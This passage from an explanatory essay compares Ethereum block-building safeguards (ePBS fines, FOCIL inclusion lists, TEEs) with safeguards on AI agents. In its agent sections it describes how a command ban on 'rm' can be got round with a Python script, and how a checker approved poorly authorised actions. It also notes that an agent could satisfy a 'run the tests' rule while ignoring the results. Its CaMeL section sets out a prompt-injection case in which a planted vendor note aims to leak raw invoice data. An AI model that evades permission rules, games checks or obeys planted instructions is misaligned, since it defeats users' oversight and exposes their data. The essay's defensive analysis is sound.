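They also assumed a later deadline than the current one. Blobs were due at ten seconds and took about two to spread, which left eight seconds to decide. The committee now votes at nine seconds, which would leave seven. But a recent change in how Ethereum distributes blobs lets a builder publish nearly enough of the data early and hold back a small remainder, which may need only about 0.4 seconds to spread. The eight-second estimate is therefore still roughly right.

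### Making the option cost something

Ethereum's developers could shorten the window. In the historical data, a four-second window cut the number of blocks worth withholding by more than half, and a two-second window by more than 77%. But the long window is one of the upgrade's main benefits. It gives data about nine seconds to spread instead of two, which allows larger blocks, according to ethereum.org's page *Glamsterdam*. One participant in the Flashbots forum discussion *The Free Option Problem in ePBS* argued that any system with a later deadline for part of the data gives the builder some option to withhold it.

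The alternative is a fine of *f*, which makes withholding profitable only when *v* + *g* < −*f*. A fine of 0.075 ETH would have removed about three-quarters of the cases, and one of 0.5 ETH about 87%. The largest cases would have remained profitable. On 5 August 2024, the 0.5 ETH fine would have cut the share of blocks worth withholding from 3.8% to 0.3%, but the total value of the option would have fallen only from 48 ETH to 22 ETH. Seven blocks accounted for more than half of the 48 ETH.

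Because no single fine suits both quiet and volatile days, Mazorra and colleagues also designed one that adjusts itself. If *p* is the current fine, the next one is

max(0, *p* − *η*(*α* − *y*)),

where *α* is the share of withheld payloads that Ethereum is willing to tolerate, *η* sets the speed of adjustment, and *y* is 1 if the builder has just withheld a payload and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1% and the speed they tested, one withheld payload raises the fine by about 0.012 ETH, and it takes 999 normal slots, or a little over three hours, to bring it back down.

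In the historical data, this kept withholding to 0.096% of blocks with an average fine of only 0.104 ETH. A later forum post, *Dynamic Penalties for ePBS*, found that the results barely changed when the fine responded to the past hour or the past day.

A fine for withholding a payload would also fall on honest builders whose connections failed, because the protocol can't distinguish the two cases. Honest builders would therefore need extra money in reserve, and small ones might stay out of the market. A proposer and a builder could also avoid the fine by dealing privately. The current specification mentions variable penalties as a possible remedy but doesn't include any.

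### Who could post a bond for an agent

An agent has no money of its own, and the threat of losing a deposit wouldn't deter a program the way it deters a firm. The deposit would have to come from someone who can make the agent safer. The company that trains the model can do that, but it has little control over the tools and accounts its customers connect. A business that offers an agent for one purpose, such as booking trains, is probably a better candidate. It chooses the tools, can limit what they do, and already has some idea of how often bookings go wrong.

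The harder problem is deciding when to take the bond. Under ePBS, the protocol counts votes on the proposer's block and checks whether the payload joined the chain. Nobody judges whether the payload is good, so a builder that delivers on time keeps its deposit even if the payload is full of sandwich attacks.

The deposit may do nothing to discourage such payloads. In the simulations in *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value*, builders that exploited users' transactions kept winning the auctions, and inequality in profits rose from 0.17 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 0.17 is for a system in which validators build their own blocks, so much of that rise has presumably already happened under MEV-Boost.

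An agent's bond could work in the same mechanical way for a few kinds of failure. A travel company could promise customers £200 whenever its agent charges more than their limit, since the payment record would show the overcharge. Such a promise would be hard to make for booking a train the customer wouldn't have wanted, because customers could claim that about any journey they regretted.

Compensation also depends on someone noticing the harm. In the earlier example, one email in 2,000 led to a loss of £20,000, an average of £10 per email sent. If a bond pays £5,000 per mistake but the sender discovers and can prove only half the mistakes, it returns an average of £1.25 per email. The sender still bears the other £8.75, and whoever provides the bond will want at least £1.25 for it. A bond on these terms helps mainly if it pushes the provider to make fewer mistakes. It could also make senders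 careless, much as ePBS will leave proposers indifferent to whether a payload is valid.

### Rules about what a block must contain

A fine for missing payloads doesn't stop builders from leaving out particular transactions. Ethereum's developers plan to address that in Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint 9* (2026), they have chosen fork-choice enforced inclusion lists, or FOCIL, as Hegotá's main change to the rules for agreeing on blocks.

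In each slot, the protocol will pick a committee of 16 validators. Each member publishes a list of transactions waiting on the public network that the next block should contain. The block's builder must include all the listed transactions that are still valid, as long as there is room. Attesters keep the lists they received in time and vote only for a block that satisfies those lists.

The proposer doesn't need to read the payload to enforce this, and the builder can put the listed transactions anywhere in the block. The rule is also hard to evade, because a single committee member is enough to get a transaction onto a list. If a share *h* of validators would list a transaction that every builder refuses, the chance that at least one of the 16 does so is

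1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁶.

The chance is 81% if one validator in ten is willing, and 97% if one in five is. A sender who fails in one slot can try again in the next.

Inclusion lists don't restrict what else the block contains, so a builder can include a listed transaction and still carry out a sandwich attack on it. FOCIL also protects only transactions that the committee can see, so it doesn't help someone who sends a trade privately to one builder.

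FOCIL is at an early stage. Eight of Ethereum's 11 main client programs had prototypes when its supporters wrote *Hegotá Headliner Proposal*. *focil-devnet-0 spec* set a target of 31 August 2026 for the first test network for developers. Developers hope to release Hegotá in the second quarter of 2027, but that looks optimistic while Glamsterdam still has no release date.

### Promises made before signing

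A proposer can also bind itself to a rule. In a preconfirmation, it promises before its slot to include a specific transaction, usually for a fee. *SoK* describes Commit-Boost, a program that handles several kinds of promise through one interface and works with MEV-Boost.

A proposer that has made such a promise and then signs blind cannot see whether the builder included the transaction, but the builder can prove it with the tree of hashes. In the four-item tree described earlier, the builder would prove that the third transaction is present by revealing it, the hash of its neighbour and the hash of the other pair. The proposer would recompute the root from these and compare it with the one in the header. For a real payload, this takes about 20 hashes, and the other transactions stay secret.

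Proving that a transaction is absent is harder than proving that it is present, because it could be anywhere in the list. A builder can prove with little computation that a payload contains a promised payment, but can't use the same method to prove that it contains no sandwich attack.

### Permission rules for agents

The rules people set for agents are mostly prohibitions. In Claude Code, a user can write rules that allow certain actions, forbid others, or require approval each time. The program applies these rules before auto mode's classifier evaluates an action, so a model's reasoning can't override a prohibition. A rule given to the classifier only as written instructions is weaker. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised.

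Code enforces a rule exactly as written, which may not be what the user meant. Suppose a user tires of prompts about a test script and allows every command that begins with "python". The rule permits any Python program the agent writes, including one that deletes the user's files or sends them elsewhere. Auto mode suspends rules this broad and leaves narrower ones in force. Many people seem to want broad rules, though, since most Claude Code users had at some point switched off some or all of its prompts.

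A prohibition can be too narrow in the same way. If a rule forbids "rm", the usual command for deleting files, an agent tidying a folder may still delete files with a short Python program. The agent may not be trying to evade the rule, since agents routinely try another method when one fails.

FOCIL avoids this weakness because attesters examine the finished block, regardless of how the builder assembled it. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a limit on effects that the operating system enforces. If the agent's whole process can write only to one folder, the same limit applies to "rm", Python and every other program it runs. A price limit that payment software enforces, like the £50 cap on the train ticket, works the same way.

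Someone still has to choose which effects the rules should cover. Restricting an agent to the project folder protects family photographs stored outside it, but not the project's own files. A more specific rule might protect the folder of original data inside the project, if the user thinks of that before the agent starts. Yang and colleagues' tests showed that such foresight clearly helps, but their rules came from an answer key, which a real user doesn't have.

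Users could also borrow from FOCIL and write rules about what must happen. Software can easily check rules such as "run the tests before you finish" or "save a copy before changing the database", and users can write them without imagining every possible mistake. A saved copy makes many unforeseen mistakes easy to undo. But an agent could satisfy the first rule by running the tests and ignoring their result, just as a builder can include a transaction and still exploit it.

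A permission that stays open lets its holder choose when to use it. On a volatile day, a few seconds of choice may be worth several ETH to a builder. An agent usually has nothing to gain from waiting, but circumstances may change while it works. If a user approves a share sale on Monday and the agent makes it on Thursday, the approval still covers the sale even though the user might no longer want it. A time limit on the approval would prevent this with almost no downside.

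### Proving that a hidden payload is valid

Trusted hardware could let a builder prove more about a payload while keeping it secret. Some processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine. The machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read the program's data or change what it does. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement that identifies the program that ran and its result.

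In a system such as TEE-Boost, the builder would put its payload into a protected program that does the relay's usual checks, then releases the header and the payment amount with an attestation. The proposer would check the attestation and sign the header, knowing that the payload was valid and how much it paid, without seeing its transactions.

This would have stopped Manifold's false bids, because the builder could not have obtained an attestation for an amount the payload didn't pay. But the builder owns the machine, and a block worth hundreds of ETH would give it a good reason to try to extract the processor's signing key, which would let it attest to anything.

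Even a perfect proof of validity doesn't ensure that the payload will appear. The builder can unplug the machine after the proposer signs, and a valid payload that nobody receives leaves the slot as empty as an invalid one. To prevent this, somebody else needs a copy that they can release without the builder's help. The builder might give a relay the whole payload, which brings back the need for trust, or give an encrypted copy to a committee whose members can decrypt it only by acting together after the proposer signs. ePBS instead makes the builder pay whether or not the payload appears, so a proof of validity is worth much less to the proposer.

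Hardware can also prove that someone followed a rule without proving anything about a payload. Under ePBS, proposers will receive bids directly, so they can wait, show early bids to other builders, and invite higher ones. In a model by Liu and colleagues, this freedom can hurt proposers. Builders expect their early bids to be used against them, so those with less valuable blocks start by bidding zero to hide what they would pay. The proposer then waits for better bids and runs a greater risk of publishing too late.

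A proposer would do better if it could commit to a policy beforehand, but a small validator has no reputation to make its promise believable. Liu and colleagues suggest letting a TEE determine when to stop the auction and which bids to disclose. In their numerical examples, this raised proposers' revenue by 25% to 27% over a simple auction in which the highest bidder pays its bid. A company could perhaps use similar hardware to prove to customers that its agent had run under particular permission rules, though customers would still have to judge the rules themselves.

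### Limiting where an agent can send data

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to provide guarantees of this kind against prompt injection. It divides the agent's work between two language models. The first reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never reads the files or web pages involved. The second extracts information from that material, but can't use any tools.

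An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the first model's instructions step by step. It labels every piece of data with its source and permitted recipients, and carries those labels over to anything made from the data. Before each action, it checks the labels against policies and either continues, refuses or asks the user.

For the user who wanted to send an auditor "summary totals only", the first model would write a program that reads the invoices, adds them up and emails the result. The vendor's planted note reaches only the second model, which can't add a step to the program. If the program still tried to attach the raw rows, the interpreter would stop the email because the rows' labels don't allow the auditor to receive them.

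Hossain and colleagues' monitor also tracks where data came from, but the agent it monitors can still choose its next step after reading a malicious file. CaMeL fixes the sequence of steps before the agent opens the file, which makes the guarantee stronger but the agent less flexible. A request such as "do whatever the client asks in this email" is difficult for CaMeL because the first model has to write the program without access to the client's instructions. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

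The guarantee covers only the flow of data. A planted note could still give a false figure, which the second model would extract and the program would add to the total. The first model could also misunderstand the request and write a secure program for the wrong task. Someone also has to write the policies, and if these are too strict, the interpreter keeps asking for permission and the user goes back to clicking "Allow" each time.

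### What can be stated precisely enough to prove

The safeguards on both sides work only for properties that a program can test without guessing what someone wanted:

| Property | Can a program test it? |
|---|---|
| The payload obeys Ethereum's rules | Yes, by running it |
| The payload contains a promised transaction | Yes, from about 20 hashes |
| The payload arrived within six seconds | Yes, by a vote of validators who saw it or didn't |
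| The payload contains no sandwich attack | Only for patterns that someone has defined |
| The payment is no more than £50 | Yes |
| The agent changed nothing outside one folder | Yes, if the operating system enforces the limit |
| The auditor receives nothing derived from raw rows except totals | Yes, if software tracks every step |
| The email says what the user would have wanted | No |

The fourth row partly explains why relays had trouble with their promises about content. A program can search for a purchase, a victim's order and a sale in that sequence, but a trader can split the sale in two or put it in the next block. Each new definition catches some of these variations but may also catch an innocent trader who bought and sold around the same time.

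Even a precise rule can permit the harm it was written to prevent. For example, CaMeL might allow the agent to send the auditor only the total for each supplier. If a supplier sent just one invoice that month, its total reveals the amount on that invoice, which the user meant to keep private.
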